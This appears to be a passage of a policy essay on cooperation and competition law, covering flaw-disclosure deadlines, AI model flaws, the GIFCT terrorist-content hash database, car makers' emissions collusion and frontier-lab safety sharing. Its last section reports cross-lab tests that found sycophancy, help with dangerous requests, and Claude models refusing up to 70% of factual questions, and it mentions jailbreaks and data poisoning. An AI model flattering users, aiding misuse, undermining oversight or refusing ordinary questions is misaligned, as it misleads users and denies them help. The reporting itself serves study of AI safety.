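In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software first. The partners included competitors such as Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon.

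Anthropic alone decided whom to admit and when to release the model more widely, so the arrangement carried less antitrust risk than a joint decision by several labs would have. But it also brought back the problem of 2018 in a new form, because an organisation outside the project had to wait for someone else to find the flaws in its software, or for attackers to get a similar tool.

AI can search many programs for flaws at once, but someone who knows the program usually has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. For free software, that person may be an unpaid volunteer.

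A fixed deadline works badly when flaws are reported faster than they can be fixed. If a project receives 100 valid reports a month and can fix 40, a 90-day deadline means that about 60 flaws a month will eventually become public without a fix. A longer deadline would only delay this.

Project Zero is nevertheless shortening its deadline. Its researchers now find several flaws a week in products where they once found a few a year, according to *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026). Since 13 November 2026 they have published every flaw 90 days after reporting it, with no grace period. The deadline will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. Flaws that attackers are already using have a separate deadline of seven days.

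Under the previous policy, Project Zero normally waited 30 days after a timely fix before publishing details, to give users time to install it. If a company fixed a flaw on day 47, Project Zero published the details on day 77, and if the company took until day 90, it published them on day 120. It now publishes on day 90 in both cases, so the faster company's users have 43 days to install the update and the slower company's users have none.

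Silvanovich argues that the old waiting period no longer protected anyone, because attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately. Leaving a flaw unfixed has also become more dangerous, since several people may find it independently. Both points are convincing, but they weaken Project Zero's earlier argument that publishing an unfixed flaw does little harm. If AI can turn a fix into an attack within hours, it can probably do the same with a published report.

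The software companies raised this concern when Project Zero consulted them. They also feared that engineers would fix the flaws Google reported ahead of more serious ones, or give up on deadlines they could not meet. Project Zero decided to shorten the period in stages because of these objections. It may still grant rare exceptions, which it would need for cases like the two above. The DNS vendors took 99 days from their meeting to their release, and the processor companies took 216 days from Horn's report to publication.

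### Flaws in the models themselves

Researchers have begun to apply the same procedure to AI models. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, found that ChatGPT could reproduce passages of its training data, including people's contact details. They reported the flaw to OpenAI, a competitor of Google DeepMind, on 30 August and gave it 90 days to respond before publishing on 28 November. The disclosure required no new institution or law.

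A weakness often affects more than one company. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found that inputs that defeated the safeguards of freely available models frequently worked on commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic too. They told the companies before publishing. Labs train their models on similar data with similar methods, so a researcher who finds a problem in one model has good reason to suspect it in the others. However, a researcher outside the labs may not know whom to tell, and may break a company's terms of use just by testing.

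In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, programmes at each developer that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and shared infrastructure for passing reports to every developer that might have the same flaw. The shared infrastructure would have a role similar to CERT/CC's. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, has an information-sharing agreement that partly fills this role, but only for its members.

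Smaller developers and SpaceXAI are left out. Just Security reports that even at the large labs, lawyers are reluctant to let researchers directly contact their counterparts at other labs. The 2015 Act covers a flaw that lets someone break into an AI company's computers, but it less clearly covers a model that gives dangerous biological advice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically address artificial intelligence. Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should add distillation attacks to them, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs.

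A flaw in an AI model may have no patch. In ordinary software, an engineer can often trace a flaw to particular lines of code and correct them. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and people usually can't identify which ones cause a flaw. Developers can train the model further or add a separate filter that blocks certain requests, but these measures may only make the bad behaviour rarer, and slightly different inputs may bring it back.

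Developers also cannot recall a model once they have released it for anyone to download. They can publish a corrected version, but they cannot make people delete the old one.

Embargoes are based on the expectation that a few months of secrecy will end with a fix. If no fix is coming, publishing on day 90 gives attackers a method that may keep working, while waiting indefinitely leaves other developers and the public uninformed. A sensible compromise would be to give the technical details to all affected developers and, where the danger is serious, the government, while telling the public only what kind of harm is possible. FIRST describes such limited announcements for ordinary software, particularly when many companies are involved and the secret would be hard to keep. But these announcements normally include a date for releasing the full details, and for some AI flaws there might be no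 safe date.

Each lab could then add filters, restrict access or withdraw its flawed model on its own. If the labs agreed to withdraw their models together, or to release no new ones until someone found a fix, they would be restricting output, which neither the 2014 statement nor the 2015 Act was written to protect.

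## The shared database of terrorist content

In late 2016, four social media companies agreed to build a shared database of digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, so that each could recognise what another had already found. Terrorist content is much harder to define than a software security flaw, which companies seldom disagree about when they warn one another. People dispute this case more than the earlier ones, partly because mistakes mostly hurt users whose posts are removed and who have no part in running the database.

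### Pressure from Europe

The companies copied a system for detecting images of child sexual abuse. In 2009 Microsoft and the researcher Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which turns a picture into a fingerprint, and non-profit organisations used it to build lists that platforms could check uploads against. Nearly everyone agrees on what belongs on those lists, but it is less clear what counts as terrorist content, since a journalist may post the same clip as a supporter, and some governments call their peaceful opponents terrorists.

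According to legal scholar Evelyn Douek's *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), technology executives raised these objections in 2016. One predicted that governments would "all come knocking" once they heard of a central database. But European legislators, reacting to attacks in Paris and Brussels, were threatening to pass laws unless the companies took "voluntary" action.

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced the database on 5 December 2016 (Kokalitcheva 2016, *Big Social Media Companies Team Up to Combat Terrorist Content*). The following June they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) to organise this and other joint work. They said in a joint statement that the forum built on discussions with the British and other governments and on the conclusions of recent G7 and European Council meetings (Microsoft 2017).

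The companies had their own reasons to cooperate too. Few people choose a social network for its policy on terrorist videos, so a company gave up little by sharing what it found. Douek adds that acting together protects each company from taking all the blame for a difficult decision.

### How one company's find reaches another

Cryptographic hashes, the kind used in the certificate logs, can find only exact copies of a video, because saving it at a lower quality changes the hash. The database therefore also uses perceptual hashes, which stay similar when the pictures look similar.

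One example is PDQ, a perceptual hash that Facebook released for others to use. It shrinks a picture to a small grid of brightness values and measures how strongly each of 256 broad patterns of light and dark appears in it. For each pattern, it records a 1 if the strength is above the median and a 0 if not. Software compares two pictures by counting how many of the 256 digits differ. Unrelated pictures differ in about 128, while a resized copy may differ in only a handful, so a company might treat 31 or fewer as a match. A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures.

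GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes how members use the database:

1. One company finds an image or video that meets GIFCT's criteria. It computes the hash and adds it to the database, with labels for the kind of content. It shares neither the picture nor any data about the user.
2. A second company hashes what its own users upload and looks for matches.
3. If it finds one, it flags the upload for human review, then decides what to do under its own rules.

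Members don't have to remove content just because another member added its hash to the database. This is GIFCT's main answer to most of the criticism it receives, but it holds only if members have enough staff to check their matches.

### The Christchurch attack

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. The broadcast had fewer than 200 views while it was live, and nobody reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. By the time Facebook removed the video, it had about 4,000 views and someone had posted a link to a copy on 8chan, a message board.

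Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours. It blocked 1.2 million during upload, but about 300,000 appeared on the site before being removed. The filter therefore missed one in five of the copies Facebook found, and the number it never found is unknown.

Rosen (2019), in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, gave Facebook's explanation of how copies of the video evaded matching. Some people edited it deliberately to avoid detection, but many others changed it enough by accident when they filmed a television, recorded their screens or cut the footage into new formats. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct variants, and used an experimental system to match the soundtrack when the picture had changed too much. Official Islamic State propaganda had been easier to block because ordinary users and news channels rarely passed it on.

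*Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reports that Facebook shared more than 800 distinct videos with other companies through the database. This gave those companies a head start on material they might otherwise have had to find themselves. But a database of known content could not detect the original broadcast, because there was no earlier copy to match.

The shared hashes also reflected one company's judgement about what to ban. Facebook had banned the footage even in news reports and in posts condemning the attack. That was defensible in the circumstances, but another platform might reasonably have allowed a short news clip. Douek points out that outsiders could not tell whether the 800 hashes included such clips, or what proportion of the variants in circulation they covered.

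### The incident protocol

After Christchurch, GIFCT's members agreed on an emergency procedure, the Content Incident Protocol. Once GIFCT's board activated it, members would share hashes of an attacker's footage and GIFCT would inform the governments concerned. According to GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol*, each activation ended when members could confirm that the amount of content had noticeably fallen. The companies rehearsed the protocol in September 2019 at the headquarters of Europol, the EU's police agency.

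A month later, on 9 October, a gunman streamed his attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany, and GIFCT used the protocol for the first time. Members shared hashes of 36 distinct videos before ending the protocol the next morning. VOX-Pol's *What can we learn from the online response to the Halle terrorist attack* concluded that large and small platforms had acted promptly, and that the video spread widely only on fringe sites.

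The drop from more than 800 variants to 36 is encouraging, but faster removal may explain only part of it. People may also have been less interested in spreading the second video.

GIFCT used the protocol again in May 2020, after a shooting in Glendale, Arizona, and a third time in May 2022, when a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. He broadcast the attack on the streaming service Twitch, which cut him off within two minutes. The attack began at 2:30 pm and GIFCT activated the protocol at 4:52 pm, according to the ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism and extremism. By the following evening, members had added hashes of about 740 images and 130 videos.

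Footage of the Buffalo attack still spread. Counter Extremism Project's *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online* reported more than three million views across several sites. Two of those sites, Vimeo and Streamable, joined GIFCT only in 2024. But Facebook and Twitter, both founding members, were also slow to remove the footage. Some links stayed on Facebook for up to nine hours, and Twitter still had clips more than a day later.

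In September 2025 GIFCT replaced the protocol with a broader set of responses, most of which involve sharing background information and advice. It activated its incident procedures, old and new, 14 times that year. Only two of these activations, for stabbings in Finland and Russia, let members share hashes of an attacker's own footage.

### Membership and departures

GIFCT began operating as an independent non-profit in 2020, with its own staff and executive director. The first director was Nicholas Rasmussen (GIFCT, 2022). The founding companies limited GIFCT's independence by keeping control of the board that supplies its budget.

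GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025. Seven had joined that year, including TikTok, Snap, Roblox and the AI lab Anthropic, and only X, formerly Twitter, had left. GIFCT said X wanted to focus on its own safety work. According to Khaleej Times, *The Sunday Times* had earlier reported that other members thought X's seat on the board damaged GIFCT's credibility because of Hamas content on the platform. X was no longer on the board by the time GIFCT (2025) published its report for 2024.

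A founding company could therefore leave, and GIFCT had no way to stop it. Membership has conditions, such as a public ban on terrorist activity and regular transparency reports, but nobody requires platforms to join, whereas Chrome requires certificate authorities to use the public logs.

The database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025. They represent about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. GIFCT reported the same number of distinct items a year earlier, but the number of hashes grew by 123,500 over the year, so many of the new hashes may be for altered copies of known items. GIFCT lists 23 companies and services that use the database or are connecting to it, but Anthropic and TikTok are not among them.

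### "Content cartels"

Douek calls arrangements like this "content cartels", by which she means platforms working together to remove content or users without adequate oversight. She worries that a few companies can decide what people may say across much of the internet, and that cooperation makes these decisions harder to challenge.

Suppose a human rights group posts a video of an execution as evidence of a war crime, and one platform mistakes it for propaganda and adds its hash to the shared database. If the group then posts the video on ten other platforms and each relies on the match, one mistake has removed it from all eleven. The group may not know that a shared database was involved, and even if it wins an appeal on one platform, the hash may remain in the database for the others to use.

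Child abuse images are much easier to define than terrorist content, but even a shared list of them has caused this kind of damage. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, the British charity that keeps the list, added an album cover by the rock band Scorpions. Internet providers that used the list blocked the band's Wikipedia entry, and most British users could no longer edit Wikipedia. Such mistakes are more likely with terrorist content. YouTube has deleted more than 100,000 videos from the Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of abuses in Syria. In 2019 a French government unit ordered the Internet Archive to remove supposed terrorist propaganda that included Grateful Dead recordings.

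Neither of the last two errors is known to have come from GIFCT's database. But outsiders have little chance of finding errors there, because only GIFCT and members that have signed its information-sharing agreement have access.

Small companies have the least freedom to disagree with larger ones. JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site run by one man in Poland, became popular with Islamic State supporters, and he could not read the Arabic posts that people complained about. He could have banned Arabic altogether, but GIFCT gave him a better option, which Douek counts as a benefit for free speech. Still, someone in his position can hardly review every match, so he will tend to accept the larger companies' judgement.

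Governments also gain influence. The US Constitution prevents American legislators from banning much of the material that the companies remove. European governments got the companies to remove it by threatening legislation, and because platforms often apply one rule worldwide, Americans lost access to it too. Because the agreement was voluntary, users had no law to challenge in court. The European Union eventually passed a law that, since June 2022, has required platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order. That law at least went through a parliament, and platforms can contest the orders.

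Douek doesn't want platforms to stop cooperating, because banned groups move to sites with weaker defences. She thinks joint action is reasonable for footage of extreme violence like the Christchurch video, with proper oversight, but that each platform should decide for itself, and openly, what counts as "glorification of terrorism". Going by GIFCT's own figures, roughly 70% of the hashes in its database are labelled as glorifying terrorist acts, and only 13% are linked to particular attacks. Most of the database is therefore material that Douek would leave to individual platforms. Much of it may be official Islamic State propaganda that few people would defend, but outsiders cannot check whether it is.

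### GIFCT's reforms

GIFCT has responded to some of this. A committee drawn mostly from civil society now advises the board. A 2021 human rights assessment recommended opening the board to companies other than the founders, and in late 2025 members elected Discord and Twitch to serve on it in 2026. GIFCT also commissioned START, an American terrorism research centre, to recommend ways to make the database more accurate and transparent.

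Another reform widened the database's scope. The database at first covered only groups on a United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State, which left out white supremacists. In 2019 GIFCT added attackers' own footage, and it later added manifestos and other propaganda, using criteria based on behaviour. The new rules are fairer, but they leave more to the companies' judgement, which is another source of criticism.

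Douek's most important demand was for independent audits, and GIFCT has made much less progress on these. It lets members comment on one another's hashes, and reports that the vast majority of comments agree with the labels. But only about 2% of hashes have feedback, and members choose which ones to comment on, so the agreement is weak evidence about the other 98%.

An auditor could learn more from a random sample. If 3% of entries were wrong, checking 1,000 would normally give an estimate within about one percentage point of the true rate. But the auditor would need the original pictures, because nobody can reconstruct a picture from its hash, and members delete originals when their retention periods end. Platforms would have to either keep some very unpleasant material for longer, which creates privacy problems, or stop sharing hashes they can no longer justify.

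### Competition law

There appears to be no public record of the founders asking the Justice Department for a business review letter. As with the FIDO Alliance, the project's design provides most of the legal protection. Members share technical data unrelated to prices, and each decides for itself what to remove. A rule that every member must delete every match, or ban the user who posted it, would look much more like a joint refusal to deal. The 2015 law that protects the sharing of cybersecurity information probably helps little, because propaganda videos are not a threat to computer systems.

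A lawsuit can stop an industry group's work before a court rules, as happened to another group, the Global Alliance for Responsible Media. In August 2024 X brought an antitrust case against this advertisers' initiative over an alleged boycott that X said had cost it billions of dollars. Webster (2024) reported that two days later the initiative's parent body announced that the initiative would halt its work because it could not afford to fight the case. GIFCT is a less tempting target, since the people whose videos are removed rarely lose that much money, and its largest backers could easily pay for a defence.

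## Car makers' joint work on exhaust controls, challenged as collusion

No antitrust authority appears to have acted against the companies behind exposure notification, passkeys or the terrorist-content database over that work. Car makers, however, worked together on cleaner exhausts in the United States from the 1950s and in Europe from 2009, and both times the authorities accused them of using the joint work to avoid competing over how clean their cars would be.

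### Smog and the patent agreement of 1955

In 1951 the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit found that sunlight turns petrol vapour and nitrogen oxides into the haze that hung over Los Angeles. American car makers, which had denied that cars contributed to it, gave the problem to their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, whose members built 99% of the country's cars, trucks and buses. In spring 1955 James Zeder, a Chrysler vice president, said that companies could sometimes solve a problem of public interest faster by sharing knowledge than by competing. That July the association's members signed an agreement letting each company use the others' pollution-control patents royalty-free.

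AI labs make much the same case for joint safety research today. But pollution controls added to the cost of a car and gave the buyer nothing in return, so a company's only commercial reasons to develop one early were to look better than its rivals or to be ready when a law required it. Once every company could use the results for free, the first reason mostly disappeared.

The most detailed account of what followed is a document that Congressman Phillip Burton placed in the Congressional Record (1971). He described it as a confidential Justice Department memo recommending criminal charges. It gives the prosecutors' side of a case that never went to trial, and the prosecutors chose the quotations. Still, many of the quotations come from the companies' own papers, and some are hard to explain innocently.

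According to the memo, the companies agreed not to compete for publicity over smog controls, to announce any new device together and to install it only on an agreed date. Minutes from April 1955 record an engineer's view that "no one company should be in a position to capitalize upon" a solution. The agreement also weakened outside inventors' bargaining position. If one company negotiated a royalty of ten cents per device, the others could pay the same rate. The manager of the association's patent department agreed before a grand jury that the first price became a ceiling, but added that the inventor would sell many more devices.

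The clearest example of delay involved a simple valve. About a quarter of a car's pollution came from the crankcase, the housing around the crankshaft, and in 1959 General Motors found that a valve already used on military vehicles could remove most of that portion. The association's staff estimated that it would cost a customer about $10. The companies fitted it to 1961 models sold in California. Studebaker-Packard and American Motors were willing to fit it to all their 1962 cars nationwide, and a Ford engineer saw no reason his company could not do the same, but none of the three did. When the association asked its members for reasons to refuse, a General Motors engineer noted that the association was "specifically looking for problems that will justify a negative decision". The companies fitted the valve nationwide from the 1963 models, after Senator Maurine Neuberger threatened legislation.

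Chrysler's experience shows how the agreement affected a company that wanted to move faster. By 1961 it had a set of engine adjustments that reduced exhaust pollution. Charles Heinen, a Chrysler engineer, told a visitor from the chemical company DuPont that the rest of the industry would punish Chrysler if it sought California's approval on its own. Chrysler still delivered about 1,000 of the cleaner cars to Los Angeles County in 1964, and Ford offered the county cleaner cars the next year.

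The companies had a partial defence, since a common date can speed up slow firms as well as delay fast ones. The patent manager testified that some companies had adopted devices before they felt ready, but he conceded that companies with a finished device might have waited for the others.

### A settlement without a verdict

The grand jury heard evidence for 18 months and indicted nobody. The Justice Department then brought a civil case under section 1 of the Sherman Act on 10 January 1969. It accused the association and the four largest car makers of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents from outsiders. Fifteen states brought their own claims with the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), which gives the date of the federal case.

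The parties settled that autumn, and the companies admitted nothing. Many cities and states objected, because a verdict against the car makers would have helped them claim triple damages. Judge Jesse Curtis of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved the settlement anyway in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). He reasoned that the government was getting nearly everything it could have won at trial, and that it might have lost because its case rested on "a novel and unadjudicated theory". New York City appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court and lost in *City of New York v. United States* (1970). Because the settlement left the government's theory untested, the smog case is much better evidence of what enforcers will challenge than of what the law forbids.

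The original settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from filing joint statements with regulators, according to the court's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1981). In that order, Curtis stopped the Justice Department from quietly letting the settlement lapse. The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) replaced the settlement with narrower terms for five more years. After 13 years, the government had dropped most of its objection to shared research, and the companies could now do lawful joint research and file joint statements with regulators. They still could not agree to delay installing a device, or agree that none of them would write to a regulator on its own.

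### The AdBlue agreement

Diesel engines give off nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Many diesel cars reduce them by spraying AdBlue, a solution of urea in water, into the exhaust. The urea releases ammonia, which reacts with the nitrogen oxides over a catalyst to form nitrogen and water. Using more AdBlue makes the exhaust cleaner, up to a point, but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

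Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held technical talks about these systems. On 25 June 2009 they agreed on a range of 10,000 km between refills, according to the European Commission (2021). They assumed a car would use 0.8 to 1.0 litres of AdBlue per 1,000 km, so a tank of 8 to 10 litres would be enough for most of their cars. A car that used 2 litres per 1,000 km to clean its exhaust better would have emptied a 10-litre tank after 5,000 km. Agreeing on both tank size and range therefore limited how well the companies' cars could clean their exhaust. The companies knew that in some driving conditions more AdBlue would have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required.

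In July 2021 the European Commission found that the car makers' conduct had breached the European ban on agreements to limit technical development. EU Reporter quoted Margrethe Vestager, then in charge of competition policy, as calling it a case of "how legitimate technical cooperation went wrong". The fines came to €875 million, according to IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021). Volkswagen's share was about €502 million and BMW's about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. All three companies acknowledged their part and settled.

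The Commission had never before found a cartel that restricted only technical development, so it reduced the fines by 20%. It found no sign that the companies had coordinated on the illegal software Volkswagen used to cheat in emissions tests, according to CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*. It also dropped a similar charge about particle filters for petrol cars because it had too little evidence, Ashurst reported.

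BMW objected that it had not followed the agreement. According to BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, its tanks were well above the agreed sizes, most of its cars had two, and the Commission had recognised this. But the Commission treated the agreement as a restriction "by object", meaning harmful by its nature, so it did not need to prove that any car had become dirtier. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Uncharted legal territory* (2021) explains why BMW's failure to carry out the agreement was no defence. The rule makes sense because each company had learned that its rivals did not plan to clean exhaust much better than the law required, which gave it less reason to try.

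### What the car makers were allowed to do

On the day of the decision, the Commission's competition department also told the companies which of their joint work it saw no reason to pursue. The letter, published as the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), covers eight activities:

- They could standardise the filler neck of the AdBlue tank, so that drivers could use any bottle or pump.
- They could write common specifications for parts, because these set minimum requirements and each company could demand more.
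- They could build a shared software platform for dosing AdBlue, because each company set the doses for its own models.
- They could focus their joint development on liquid AdBlue systems, because each remained free to develop and sell something else.
- They could discuss quality standards for AdBlue itself.
- They could discuss how a car should warn its driver that the tank was running low, which few people consider when choosing a car.
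- They could plan a network of places to refill, as long as they shared their data on expected demand only as anonymous totals.
- They could prepare a common position on future laws, as long as they did not use the talks to coordinate what they sold.

This generous list includes most of the engineering cooperation. The companies got into trouble over a few numbers that set how well the finished system would work. The letter gives only the department's view and is not a formal decision. It also came almost seven years after the conduct had ended, so it could not have helped the companies avoid the fines. BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen later asked the Commission for guidance before setting up a group to negotiate patent licences together, according to Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector*.

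### Safety as a defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected American engineers' argument that less competition would make people safer. The car makers had not made that argument.

The society's code of ethics barred members from competing on price. An engineer could not quote a fee until the client had chosen whom to hire. The society argued that engineers who had to underbid one another would cut corners and make bridges and buildings dangerous. The Court held that even under the rule of reason, a defence could not rest on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable", so it did not ask whether the society was right about safety. If some industry is too dangerous for competition, Congress has to make the exception. A profession may still have ethical rules that help competition work, such as rules against deceptive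 bids.

The ruling therefore prevents rivals from justifying an agreement not to compete by arguing that competition makes them careless. The argument that racing makes AI labs neglect safety is nearly the same. The Court made no exception for harm to third parties, though most people who cross a bridge did not hire its engineer. This weakens the reply a lab could make, that an AI accident might harm millions of people who never bought anything from it.

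### Standards turned against a rival

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), one of two later rulings on standards bodies, concerned a safety device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market, but Hydrolevel had begun to win customers with a version that included a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He and his colleagues met the chairman and helped draft a question to the society about time delays. The chairman wrote the reply, which suggested that such devices might be unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed the reply to customers, and Hydrolevel eventually went out of business.

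The Supreme Court held the society liable for what its volunteers did in its name, even though it had not approved their plan and gained nothing from it. A standards body therefore has to watch for conflicts of interest among the people who speak for it.

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the pipes, traditionally steel, that protect electrical wiring. Indian Head made plastic ones and proposed that a private fire-safety association allow them in its electrical code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. An expert panel approved the proposal. Without breaking any of the association's rules, steel companies then recruited 230 people to join it and vote at its annual meeting, which rejected the proposal by 394 votes to 390.

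The steel companies argued that the law protects attempts to influence governments. The Court held that they had no such immunity because they had voted in a private body made up partly of competitors. Rivals may argue for or against a standard on its technical merits, but they cannot pack the meeting to keep out a competing product. A small group of AI labs that wrote a release test would face the same suspicion if the test happened to suit their own models and exclude cheaper ones.

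### A minimum or a ceiling

The car cases suggest judging joint safety work by whether the agreement sets a minimum that each firm may exceed or limits how well or how soon it may act. The common specifications for AdBlue parts were a minimum, and BMW's engineers could demand a better part than they required. The 10,000 km range in effect limited how well the cars cleaned their exhaust, and the common installation date for the crankcase valve limited how soon firms could act. Chrysler expected its rivals to punish it for selling a cleaner car.

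No court has adopted this as a rule, and it has some gaps. A standard filler neck is neither a minimum nor a ceiling, but it does no harm because a different neck would not make the exhaust any cleaner. The common release date for the 2008 DNS fix was plainly a ceiling on how soon each company could protect its customers, but releasing the fix early might have endangered other companies' customers, whereas a valve on a Chrysler put no Ford driver at risk. A minimum standard can also do harm, as it did to Hydrolevel and Indian Head.

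The test is hard to apply to a coordinated delay by AI labs. The car makers limited their exhaust controls while they went on selling cars. A delay would hold back the labs' products but put no ceiling on their safety work. However, antitrust law also protects competition in products, and the delay would limit how soon each lab could release its product.

Suppose three labs agree to release no model until it passes a certain test, and one lab passes in March while the others need until June. If the first lab may release in March, the agreement looks more like a minimum standard, although it may still have delayed that lab's model. If all three must wait until June, they have agreed on a uniform date, as the car makers allegedly did. To defend it, they would have to argue that competing to release sooner is dangerous, and the Supreme Court refused to consider that argument when the engineers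 made it.

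## What frontier AI labs have built together so far

Frontier AI labs have mostly built a channel for warning one another about dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models, and in September 2026 they and Google were reportedly planning a standards body. No frontier labs have announced an agreement to hold their models back until a common date, although plaintiffs who sued four of them that month allege something close to it.

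### The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum was supposed from the start to give companies a trusted way to share safety information, but its members took 20 months to sign an agreement. For the last year of that time, the Forum was working out with their experts and lawyers what they could share, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, which came out on 28 March 2025. All the members signed. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

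- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do things its developer trained it to refuse, and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the material a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to get into a model without permission or to manipulate it. Members can share who is behind an attempt and what methods they use.
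- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human direction.

Sharing information about capabilities is the most delicate of these. A software company that warns others of a flaw reveals little about its plans, but a lab that reports a dangerous new ability also shows its rivals how far it has got. The agreement therefore limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, such as designing tests, improving filters and preparing for incidents. Nobody can fully enforce these limits, because an engineer who learns that a rival's model can do something new will still know it when planning the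 next model.

In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test data for "dual-use" prompts, questions about biology or computer security that either a researcher or a criminal might ask (the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*). In May it said the shared information had led to concrete improvements across member firms.

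Neither report gives the number of exchanges or describes a flaw that one company fixed because another had warned it. The Forum has a good reason not to publish working jailbreaks, but a count would not help attackers, and GIFCT publishes one for its database of terrorist content. The agreement is in operation, but outsiders have to rely on the Forum's own account of how well it works.

The agreement is also voluntary, so a member that discovers something embarrassing can keep it to itself. The Forum acknowledged in May that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. In February it had announced plans to try sharing with frontier AI companies outside the Forum, and it was still working on this in May.

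### Joint detection of distillation

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. They were mainly worried about Chinese competitors using the outputs of American models to train their own.

Labs can detect attempts to copy their models more easily by working together. Someone who wants to copy a model needs many of its answers, and can spread the questions across many accounts and several labs so that no single lab sees the whole pattern. If one lab finds 500 accounts sending variations of the same question, it can tell the others what wording to look for, and they can search their own records for it.

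The report seems to conflict with testimony by Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, that its members had not discussed how to counter distillation. The most likely explanation is that detecting distillation and countering it are different activities. Companies can share signs of an attack and then decide separately how to respond. If they discussed countermeasures, they could easily end up agreeing to ban the same customers or stop selling in the same country, which might be an illegal joint refusal to deal. A careful director would want to keep that discussion out of the Forum. The difference may also arise because the report concerned only three of the six members and work that had just begun.

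Joint detection also appears to be a working system, though the only public source for this is people familiar with the matter, and the Forum did not mention distillation in its February or May report. Distillation probably counts as a "threat" under the 2025 agreement, and it can be a safety problem because the copy may lack the original's safeguards. But all three labs lose customers to it, so they have a strong commercial reason to fight it. Their cooperation here is weak evidence that they would cooperate on something that would reduce their sales.

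### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Each gave the other access through its developer API and relaxed some of its usual filters, so that the tests would show how the models themselves behaved. Both companies published their results on 27 August.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine human oversight. It found that o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse and were more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including ones about biological weapons. All the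 models from both companies except o3 showed some sycophancy.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, so they made few mistakes but were not very useful. OpenAI's models answered more questions but were wrong more often.

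These results are a poor guide to which company's products were safer, because each company knew its own models better and had developed its tests while working on them, and customers use the models with the filters on. But both companies published findings unflattering to their own models, which they might not have done if each had tested only its own.

The companies left out unreleased models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI launched that August after the testing. This avoided the legal problem Felstead raised, that a lab could learn about a rival's plans from its unreleased model. But it also meant the tests could not stop the release of a dangerous model.

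The access depended on goodwill. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. Anthropic called the exercise a pilot, which is fair because neither company committed to repeating it.

### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

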